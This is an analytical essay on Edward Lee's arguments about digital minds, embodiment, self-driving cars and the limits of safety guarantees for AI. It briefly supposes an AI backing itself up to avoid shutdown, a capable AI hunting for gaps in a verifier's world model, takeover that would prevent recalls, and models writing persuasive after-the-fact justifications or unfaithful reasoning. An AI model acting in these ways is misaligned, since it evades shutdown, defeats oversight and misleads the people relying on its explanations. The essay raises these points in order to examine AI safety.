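Noise affects the brain's own signals as well as a scientist's instruments. Newberry (2022) argues in *Shannon's information theory and foundations of mathematics*, a mailing-list post, that noise and limited bandwidth leave any quantity "effectively quantized" once someone measures or transmits it. A neuron that receives signals over noisy connections also gets only finitely many bits per second, so it cannot reliably use any finer detail in the cells that send them. Lee reasons this way about heredity, writing that DNA "might as well be encoded digitally" because reproduction is a noisy channel and a richer code would have no point. The same could be true of the signals between neurons.

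People's actions may have a similar limit. *Interactive Inference* (2025), a paper on how people use computers, describes experiments in which human performance at certain tasks followed a pattern like Shannon's formula.

Lee could answer that brains may be chaotic, in which case differences far too small to measure could grow into different thoughts. But a chaotic brain would amplify random noise too. A computer that added random noise could not predict what a particular person will say on a given day, but it might still behave like a person, just as a weather model can produce realistic storms without getting the dates right. Chaos would therefore be a problem for uploading a particular person's mind, but it would not limit what machines can do.

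A different objection comes from the study of black holes. The Bekenstein bound limits the entropy of any region of a given size and energy, and many physicists take this to limit the region's information too. For an object with the mass and volume of a human brain, the bound is finite, at roughly 10⁴² bits. According to Plus' *high fidelity*, related ideas about black holes led the physicist Paul Davies to change his mind about whether nature is continuous.

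Lee replies that entropy has two different meanings. When the alternatives form a list, entropy is the average number of bits needed to identify one of them. When they form a continuum, such as every possible position of a particle, entropy can still be finite, and even negative, but it is no longer a number of bits. Identifying an exact position would take infinitely many bits. Lee says that Bekenstein's formula for black holes rests on a continuous probability density, so a finite result does not imply a finite number of bits. He accuses several authors, including Lloyd, of missing this.

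The confusion is real, but Lee's reply does not refute the bound. Physicists commonly read a black hole's entropy as a count of quantum states that a measurement could in principle tell apart, and string theorists have reproduced the formula for some idealised black holes by counting such states. Even if this reading is right, nature need not be digital in every sense. A qubit, the quantum version of a bit, has a continuum of possible states, although measuring it yields at most one bit. Like Lee, Floridi (2008) rejects the digital universe in *Against digital ontology*, but he regards both digital and analogue as ways reality is presented to us, not as features of reality itself.

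### Learning by watching and learning by doing

Lee also argues that some knowledge comes only from taking part. He draws on embodied cognition, a school of psychology that he associates with Esther Thelen. She held that the mind consists in the interaction between the brain, the body and their surroundings, rather than being inside the brain and receiving data from outside. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) describes embodiment as well supported in cognitive science and developmental psychology, but more contested than the need for causal reasoning.

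*Observation and Interaction* (Lee, 2019) defines observation as using data without affecting their source, while interaction adds actions that do affect it. One of Lee's examples is a zero-knowledge proof, a way to convince someone that you know a secret without revealing it. A poster by Lee, Lederman and Niknami in *A Mathematical Theory of Cyber-Physical Systems* illustrates it with a cave in which two tunnels, A and B, meet at a locked door. Shah wants to convince Mick that she knows the door's password. She goes in by one tunnel while Mick waits outside, unable to see which. He calls out A or B at random, and she has to come out that way. Half the time, he calls the tunnel she didn't enter, so she has to open the door.

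Someone without the password would pass one round with probability 1/2 and ten rounds with probability 1/1,024. Mick can therefore become as sure as he likes, but he cannot give the proof to anyone else. Even if he filmed the rounds, a viewer could suspect the pair had agreed on the calls beforehand. Mick knows they had not, because he chose the calls himself.

Lee makes a similar point about cause and effect, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Suppose a treatment appeals more to women than to men, and women recover more often anyway. The treatment will look effective in the records even if it does nothing. Researchers can correct for sex, but not for causes they haven't thought of. A randomised trial avoids the problem because researchers assign the treatment at random. Without such an intervention, they have to rely on assumptions about what causes what.

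In a 2026 talk, *Is Information Digital? A Defense of Reality*, Lee combined these ideas with the information argument. The Lamarr Institute's *AI Colloquium with Prof. Edward A. Lee* (2026) announced the talk for March in Dortmund. In the abstract, on the AISoLA page, he asks whether you can learn to ride a bicycle by watching other people ride, and answers that learning may require getting on a bicycle, "even for a robot".

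Lee concedes a good deal with that last phrase, because a robot can get on a bicycle. He himself gives examples of digital machines interacting. Facebook's software can show different page designs to randomly chosen users and learn which one causes more clicks. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best players of the board game Go, improved by playing millions of games against itself. Lee overlooks that AlphaGo first trained on human games, but a later version, AlphaGo Zero, used none and practiced entirely inside computers. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) agrees with Lee that understanding causes requires interaction, but argues that a language model can interact by using software tools and seeing the results. Lee's argument is therefore strong against systems that learn only from recordings, but much weaker against AI agents that act and observe what happens.

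### Robots and driverless cars

In 2020 Lee thought the slow progress of robotics supported his view. Robots could fold towels, but very slowly and at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and self-driving cars seemed "actually stalled". He expected that interaction with the physical world would make machines "less digital and less algorithmic".

The remark about cars is out of date. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, now operates in 15 metropolitan areas. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. Waymo itself claims an 82% reduction in injury crashes over 271 million miles, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*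 (2026), but Loupia (2026) warns in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* that the figure depends on the method of comparison.

Waymo's driverless cars still have trouble with unusual situations. On 5 November 2026, three drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, though Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). It was the company's second freeway suspension of the year.

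These failures fit Lee's description of a messy physical world that is hard for machines to handle. They also fit a simpler explanation, that police roadblocks and freeway works are rare, so the cars have had little practice with them. In either case, the cars run on digital computers and, by these figures, crash less often than human drivers.

Robots that handle objects give Lee better evidence. In February, the Berkeley roboticist Herzig said in *Towards Structured Physical AI Models* (2026) that robots still struggle with basic tasks such as folding a shirt. He blames a shortage of data, since "robotics has no internet" and its datasets are small, costly and hard to combine. In his 2026 abstract, Lee mentions this explanation and proposes that the cause may be more fundamental. If he is right, no number of recordings will be enough. The two explanations are hard to separate in practice,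 because a robot that practises also produces data. Engineers also train walking robots in simulators before testing them on real ground, so at least some physical skill can come from interaction with a digital world.

### Selfhood and responsibility

In Rorotoko, Lee also asks whether people will ever have to hold a self-driving car accountable for its actions. He argues that an agent is responsible only if it can reason about the effects of its actions. He thinks this requires a first-person self, because nobody can establish causes by observation alone. Simple forms of selfhood are common. Worms with a couple of hundred neurons can tell their own movement from movement caused by something else, and Lee says a lot of software can do something similar. But he thinks we could never be sure that a machine had a self in the fuller sense that responsibility requires.

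To show why, he imagines a tiny universe whose inhabitants can only "tick" or "tock". In one version, each inhabitant's choice is fixed when the inhabitant comes into existence, while in the other the choice remains open until later. An observer cannot tell the two versions apart just by watching. Interacting with the inhabitants can make the observer increasingly confident, but never certain without knowing their inner structure.

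Courts do not need complete certainty, and nobody has it about other people. A harder problem is that nobody knows what experiment would reveal a self in a real AI system, whereas Lee's universe is simple enough for him to say which experiment would help. Lee leaves the question to culture and law, and warns that people will sometimes find no human to blame for what an autonomous machine did. Officials can often act without an answer. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that California changed the company's permit, which did not require officials to decide anything about the car's inner life.

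### Machines that are unlike minds

An AI could surpass people at important tasks, or endanger them, without copying a human mind. Lee agrees with part of this. In his September 2017 essay, he cites Kevin Kelly's view that technology is producing distinctly non-human intelligences. He also quotes Daniel Dennett's warning that people will overestimate what their machines understand and give them authority "far beyond their competence". That danger is greater if machines lack something that human minds have.

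Being digital also gives machines an advantage over people. Lee points out in Rorotoko that software, unlike any biological being, can be copied perfectly and sent anywhere at the speed of light. An AI system could therefore back itself up to avoid being shut down, which people will never be able to do if Lee is right about minds.

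## Whether intelligent machines can be guaranteed to behave

Engineers usually want a guarantee that a machine will never do certain things before they let it steer a car or an aircraft. Lee has spent much of his career working out how to provide such guarantees, but since 2024 he has argued that engineers cannot provide them for intelligent machines.

### Models and the things they describe

Lee borrows a principle from Hermann Kopetz, an engineer in Vienna: many properties that people ascribe to a system, such as determinism or reliability, are really properties of a model of the system. In *Leveraging Synchronized Clocks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lee (2014) adds safety to these properties. A computer program is a model in this sense, since it defines exactly one result for a given input. The program runs on what Lee (2016), in *Resurrecting Laplace's Demon*, calls "electrons sloshing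 around in silicon". This physical process takes time, uses energy and stops working if the computer falls in the ocean. The program describes none of this, so proving it correct doesn't establish how closely the chip will follow it.

Scientists judge a model by whether it matches the world, while engineers judge a chip by whether it matches its design. Lee therefore thinks deterministic models are worth building even though nothing physical is perfectly predictable, provided people can make things that match the model with high probability, as they can with digital chips. In *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015), he credits such models with much of the industrial and digital revolutions.

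The match gets worse when software has to act on the physical world at the right moment, because common programming languages leave out how long anything takes. Lee's group developed a method called Ptides to deal with this. A sensor stamps each reading with the time T, and the program waits to process it until its own clock has passed

T + C + L + E

Here C is the longest time the computation before that point can take, L is the longest network delay, and E is the largest error between clocks. With limits of 2, 5 and 1 milliseconds, the program waits 8 milliseconds. By then every earlier reading should have arrived, so the program always handles readings in the same order. If an earlier reading arrives late, one of the three limits was exceeded, and the system can treat that as a fault. Google independently developed a very similar technique for its Spanner database.

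Lee thinks engineers put up with more unpredictability than they need to. In his draft book *Deterministic Concurrency*, he attributes this unpredictability to modelling choices rather than to machines doing several things at once, according to *What Distributed Computing Got Wrong* (2026), which credits him with inspiring its argument.

Formal verification proves mathematically that a design cannot misbehave in some specified way. People often apply it to a model they wrote to describe existing software, and if the model is wrong, the proof may not apply to the software. In *Towards Building Verifiable CPS using Lingua Franca* (2023), Shaokai Lin, Manerkar, Lee and colleagues point out that such errors are hard to rule out when the software is complex and low-level. In *Verify Engineering Models, Not Scientific Models* (2025), Lin and Lee recommend verifying the design itself and deriving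 the software from it.

It is hard to see how anyone could follow that advice with a neural network. Engineers specify its arithmetic exactly, but nobody writes down what makes a pattern of pixels a pedestrian. The streets are also a problem because they existed before the car, so any model of them is a scientist's model and will leave things out.

### Where determinism runs out

In a talk and a 2016 paper, both titled *Fundamental Limits of Cyber-Physical Systems Modeling*, Lee describes three limits that no modelling technique can overcome. The first is chaos, which also makes weather hard to forecast. The second is that computers cannot fully represent continuous quantities. The third, less familiar limit is what Lee calls the incompleteness of determinism.

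A set is incomplete in this sense if a sequence inside it can approach a limit outside it. The fractions 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and so on approach the square root of 2, which is not a fraction. Lee shows that something similar happens with colliding balls. Suppose a 1 kg ball moving right and a 3 kg ball moving left, each at 1 metre per second, approach a 1 kg ball at rest between them. If the light ball arrives first, even slightly, then under the textbook rules for elastic collisions it bounces back at 2 metres per second and the other two end up at rest. If the heavy ball arrives first, all three end up moving, the two light ones to the left at 1.5 and 1.25 metres per second and the heavy one to the right at 0.25. As the gap between the two arrivals shrinks to zero, both cases approach the same event, a simultaneous hit, but their results remain different. A model that includes this event therefore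 has to allow more than one outcome.

Modelling the balls as springs gives a single answer again, but the model is then chaotic. Lee (2021), in *Determinism*, concludes that Newtonian physics admits nondeterminism and that quantum physics, despite its reputation for randomness, can be interpreted as deterministic. The philosopher Charlotte Werndl is more cautious about the first claim. In *Determinism and Indeterminism*, she argues that whether Newtonian mechanics is deterministic depends on what one takes it to be.

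This result probably matters less for safety than the other limits do. Exactly simultaneous collisions almost never happen, and nearly simultaneous ones are already unpredictable because nobody can measure the gap between them finely enough. In his 2016 talk, Lee also lists uncertainty as a limit, since nobody can build a deterministic model of what they don't know, a problem self-driving cars face on every trip.

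### Certainty and learning

Designers of autonomous systems want proof that only safe behaviour is possible. They also want the system to cope with situations it has never met. Lee (2024), in *Certainty or Intelligence*, a talk subtitled "Pick One!", says that these goals contradict each other. He takes intelligence to require adaptability, and adapting means learning from what one observes. His first argument uses Bayes' law, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

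P(S | O) = P(O | S) × P(S) / P(O)

S is a statement, such as "the car will stay in its lane", and O is an observation. P(S) is the prior, the probability someone gives to S before observing O. P(S | O) is the posterior, the probability they should give it afterwards. If the prior is 1, then P(O | S) and P(O) are equal and cancel, so the posterior is 1 whatever O is. Likewise, if the prior is 0, the posterior is 0.

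Evidence can greatly lower a prior that is slightly below 1. Suppose someone gives S a probability of 0.99 and then observes O, which has a probability of 0.1 if S is true and 0.9 if it is false. P(O) is 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.108, and the posterior is 0.099 / 0.108, about 0.92. A second, independent observation of the same kind lowers it to 0.55 and a third to 0.12, whereas a prior of 1 would still be 1 after all three.

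In *Certainty vs. Intelligence*, a longer version of the argument, Lee (2024) applies this to an accident in San Francisco in October 2023. A collision threw a pedestrian in front of a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise. The taxi braked hard, but then moved out of traffic and dragged the pedestrian, who was pinned underneath, about 20 feet. Lee imagines designers who have proved that no pedestrian could fit under the car. If the car's software held that as a certainty, no sensor reading could change its estimate of whether someone was there.

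This is a good warning about false certainties, but it does not show that certainty and intelligence are incompatible. Being certain of a true statement does not prevent learning, because there is nothing more to learn about whether it is true, and everything else remains open. The makers of AlphaGo Zero built the rules of Go into it, and it still learned to play better than any human. Safety also requires certainty mostly from the engineer, not the machine. An engineer can be sure that a mechanical limiter will keep a robot arm below a set speed while the software that drives the arm goes on learning.

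Safety engineers don't usually ask for a probability of exactly 1 either. Aviation regulators, for example, want the chance of each kind of catastrophic failure to be no more than about one in a billion per hour of flight. Evidence can change such an estimate. Lee seems to know that this part of his case is slight, since he writes in his abstract for AISoLA's 2024 conference that the point follows "rather trivially" from Bayes' theorem. He relies more on an argument about reasoning.

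### Explanations and intuition

Lee thinks people become certain of things by following rules step by step, as in a mathematical proof or an algorithm. He gives explanations the same form, defining an explanation as "a short algorithm where the well-defined rules are socially agreed upon". It starts from the facts of a case and reaches the conclusion by steps that other people accept.

An explanation of an AI system's decision has to be short because people can follow only a few steps of logic and handle only a little data at once, a limit the economist Herbert Simon called bounded rationality. An AI system may carry out trillions of arithmetic operations to produce one answer. Each operation follows a rule, but a person whose loan application the system turned down would learn nothing from a list of them. Lee therefore expects little from laws that demand "algorithmic transparency".

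Lee compares neural networks to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, the quick, intuitive kind of human thinking, as opposed to the slow, deliberate System 2. People are good at inventing reasons for quick judgements after making them. In *Deep Neural Networks, Explanations, and Rationality*, Lee (2023) cites a 2011 study which found that Israeli judges denied parole more often the longer it had been since their last food break. Any of those judges could have given a respectable reason for each decision that did not mention food. Critics later objected that the cases were not heard in random order, so hunger may not have been the cause, but the point that people invent reasons afterwards does not depend on that study.

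Machines can learn to do the same. Lee sketches an "explanation machine" that trains two networks against each other, one to write a justification for a given verdict and the other to tell its work from a human's. He and a visiting researcher, Moez Ben Haj Hmida, gave ChatGPT legal cases and asked it to justify various possible decisions. For most of the cases, it could produce a convincing explanation for any of the decisions. European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, but Lee thinks enforcing this right would backfire, because companies would train AI to provide justifications that are very hard to refute.

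This is a serious problem for anyone who accepts an explanation because it sounds good, but people can test explanations. If a bank says it refused an application because of low income, someone can raise the income in the application and see whether the decision changes. Lee also overstates his case when he concludes that there is no explanation because a full trace of the computation is useless. He points out himself that physics cannot usefully explain a war. Historians can, because they describe it at another level, and researchers may find a useful level of description for neural networks between single multiplications and the final answer. Lee mentions one early success, a method that showed which parts of a picture an image classifier relied on. In a test its inventors had set up, the method showed that the classifier was telling wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

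Lee's evidence that networks don't reason by rules came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues compared in 2023. In one question, a rabbit population multiplies by *a* each year and then loses *b* rabbits, and the models had to find *a* and *b* given that *x* rabbits become 27*x* − 26 after three years (the answer is *a* = 3 and *b* = 2). Lee called GPT-3.5's solution "all wrong, but in a surprisingly plausible way", while GPT-4 got it right. GPT-4 failed to simplify an algebraic expression when asked directly, but succeeded when asked to break the task into steps. Lee noted that GPT-4 did all this without using the computer's own flawless arithmetic. He thought that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 made mistakes like those of a four-year-old, a fifteen-year-old and a graduate student, respectively.

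Those examples are now out of date. Since late 2024, AI companies have trained models to work through problems in writing before they answer, so models now routinely break tasks into steps. They also write and run programs to do their calculations. The comparison with System 1 no longer fits the whole system, though it may still fit the network at the centre. However, the written steps may not show how the model reached its answer. They come from the same network as the answer, and Lee's worry about reasons invented to fit a decision applies to them too.

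### Working with a machine nobody can be sure of

Lee does not tell engineers to give up on AI. In the 2024 talk, he suggests three ways to live with the conflict.

The first approach, which Lee recommends for perception, is to treat AI as a sensor. Engineers have long experience with noisy instruments, and they can combine a network's detection of a pedestrian with radar readings before ordinary software decides what to do. Combining sensors works best when their errors are unrelated. Two detectors that each miss one pedestrian in a thousand would together miss one in a million if their failures were independent, but if heavy rain makes both fail, the second adds little.

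Another remedy is to limit what the AI can do, much as some aircraft block pilot commands that would take them outside safe flight. This undercuts Lee's slogan, because the limits can be simple enough to verify while the AI learns freely within them. But it is hard to know where to set them. The Cruise taxi's serious mistake was an ordinary manoeuvre, pulling out of traffic after a crash, and a rule allowing it would have seemed sensible until that night. Limits are even harder to set for an AI system that writes code or talks to people, because a harmful program or message can look harmless.

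Lee's last suggestion is formal methods. Theorem provers can handle proofs far too long for a person to follow, and model checkers can go through every state a model can reach. Lee grants that these methods get around bounded rationality, but says they give "confidence in a model, not in a system" and show little promise of coping with networks as large as today's.

AI may ease part of that problem. In the abstract of his 2026 talk on AISoLA's site, David Dill, who has worked on formal verification since 1983, says its use has been limited because the computations are enormously hard and somebody has to define what "correct" means for each system. He thinks coding agents could act like a team of experts and apply the full range of methods much faster than people, although it is a challenge to make them work systematically and show good judgement. That would help engineers verify ordinary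 software, including the software that limits an AI system, but verifying the network itself is a separate problem. At the same conference, Jeannette Wing of Columbia University called for new techniques for machine-learned models and for extending formal methods to properties such as fairness and robustness.

### An uncertain searcher and a certain checker

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in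 *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

No one could read 17 million lines, and no one needs to know how Claude came up with them. Lean checks each step against fixed rules, so it would have rejected a bad guess. The certainty came from a program much simpler than the neural network that supplied the intelligence. Lee argues that certainty is limited by how much reasoning people can follow, but this does not hold for a system built this way.

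Some researchers hope to make AI safe along similar lines. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a design with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may concern a probability, so the scheme doesn't need absolute certainty, which under Bayes' law no evidence can change. Dalrymple's coauthors include Wing and Sanjit Seshia, a Berkeley colleague with whom Lee has often written.

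Lee's distinction between model and system is the best reply to this proposal. A theorem about numbers doesn't have to match anything physical, but a world model is a scientific model and could be wrong. Suppose a proof puts the chance of disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something important. Unless something else limits the damage when the model fails, the proof only shows that the chance of disaster is at most about 1%. Unlike a bridge or an aircraft, a capable AI could make this worse by searching for places where the model is wrong. The specification is also a problem, because nobody knows how to write down "does not harm people" as precisely as mathematicians can state the Riemann hypothesis.

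Checking also has limits within mathematics. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (2024) concerns AI systems that always give an answer and treat differently worded versions of a question alike. For certain problems, no checker, even a randomized one, can detect such a system's wrong answers on every input with a probability better than one half. This argument is more rigorous than Lee's and reaches a similar conclusion. But it still allows for a checker that is certain about some problems and returns "I don't know" for the rest. Checking proofs in Lean is easier still, because whoever submits a theorem has to supply the proof.

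### What the missing guarantee means for AI risk

People who fear a takeover want assurance, before anyone switches on a very capable system, that it will not turn against them. Lee says nobody can give that assurance. If anything, this supports their fear rather than answering it, because a system whose behavior no one can guarantee is a reason for caution whether or not its makers mean well.

For most technology, people manage without guarantees because they can correct mistakes. California suspended Cruise's permits after the 2023 accident, and Cruise recalled its cars for redesign. Lee regards the recall as a kind of learning in which machines have an advantage over people, since one car's experience can improve the whole fleet. But Cruise could recall the cars only because it still controlled them, so a recall would not be possible after a takeover.

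Lee also expects AI systems to become harder to test. Companies have generally frozen a model's parameters before releasing it, which Lee thinks is wise. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot, Tay, that learned from people on Twitter, and within a day it was writing racist posts. Lee suspects that researchers will find ways to reduce such risks and let models keep learning from the people who use them. Tests done before release would then become less and less reliable as a guide to how the model behaves in use.

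"Pick one" lets people choose certainty by using simpler machines wherever a failure would be catastrophic and accepting that these machines will do less. But a company that did so might lose to a rival that chose intelligence, and by Lee's own account of how technology evolves, the rival's product would then spread instead.
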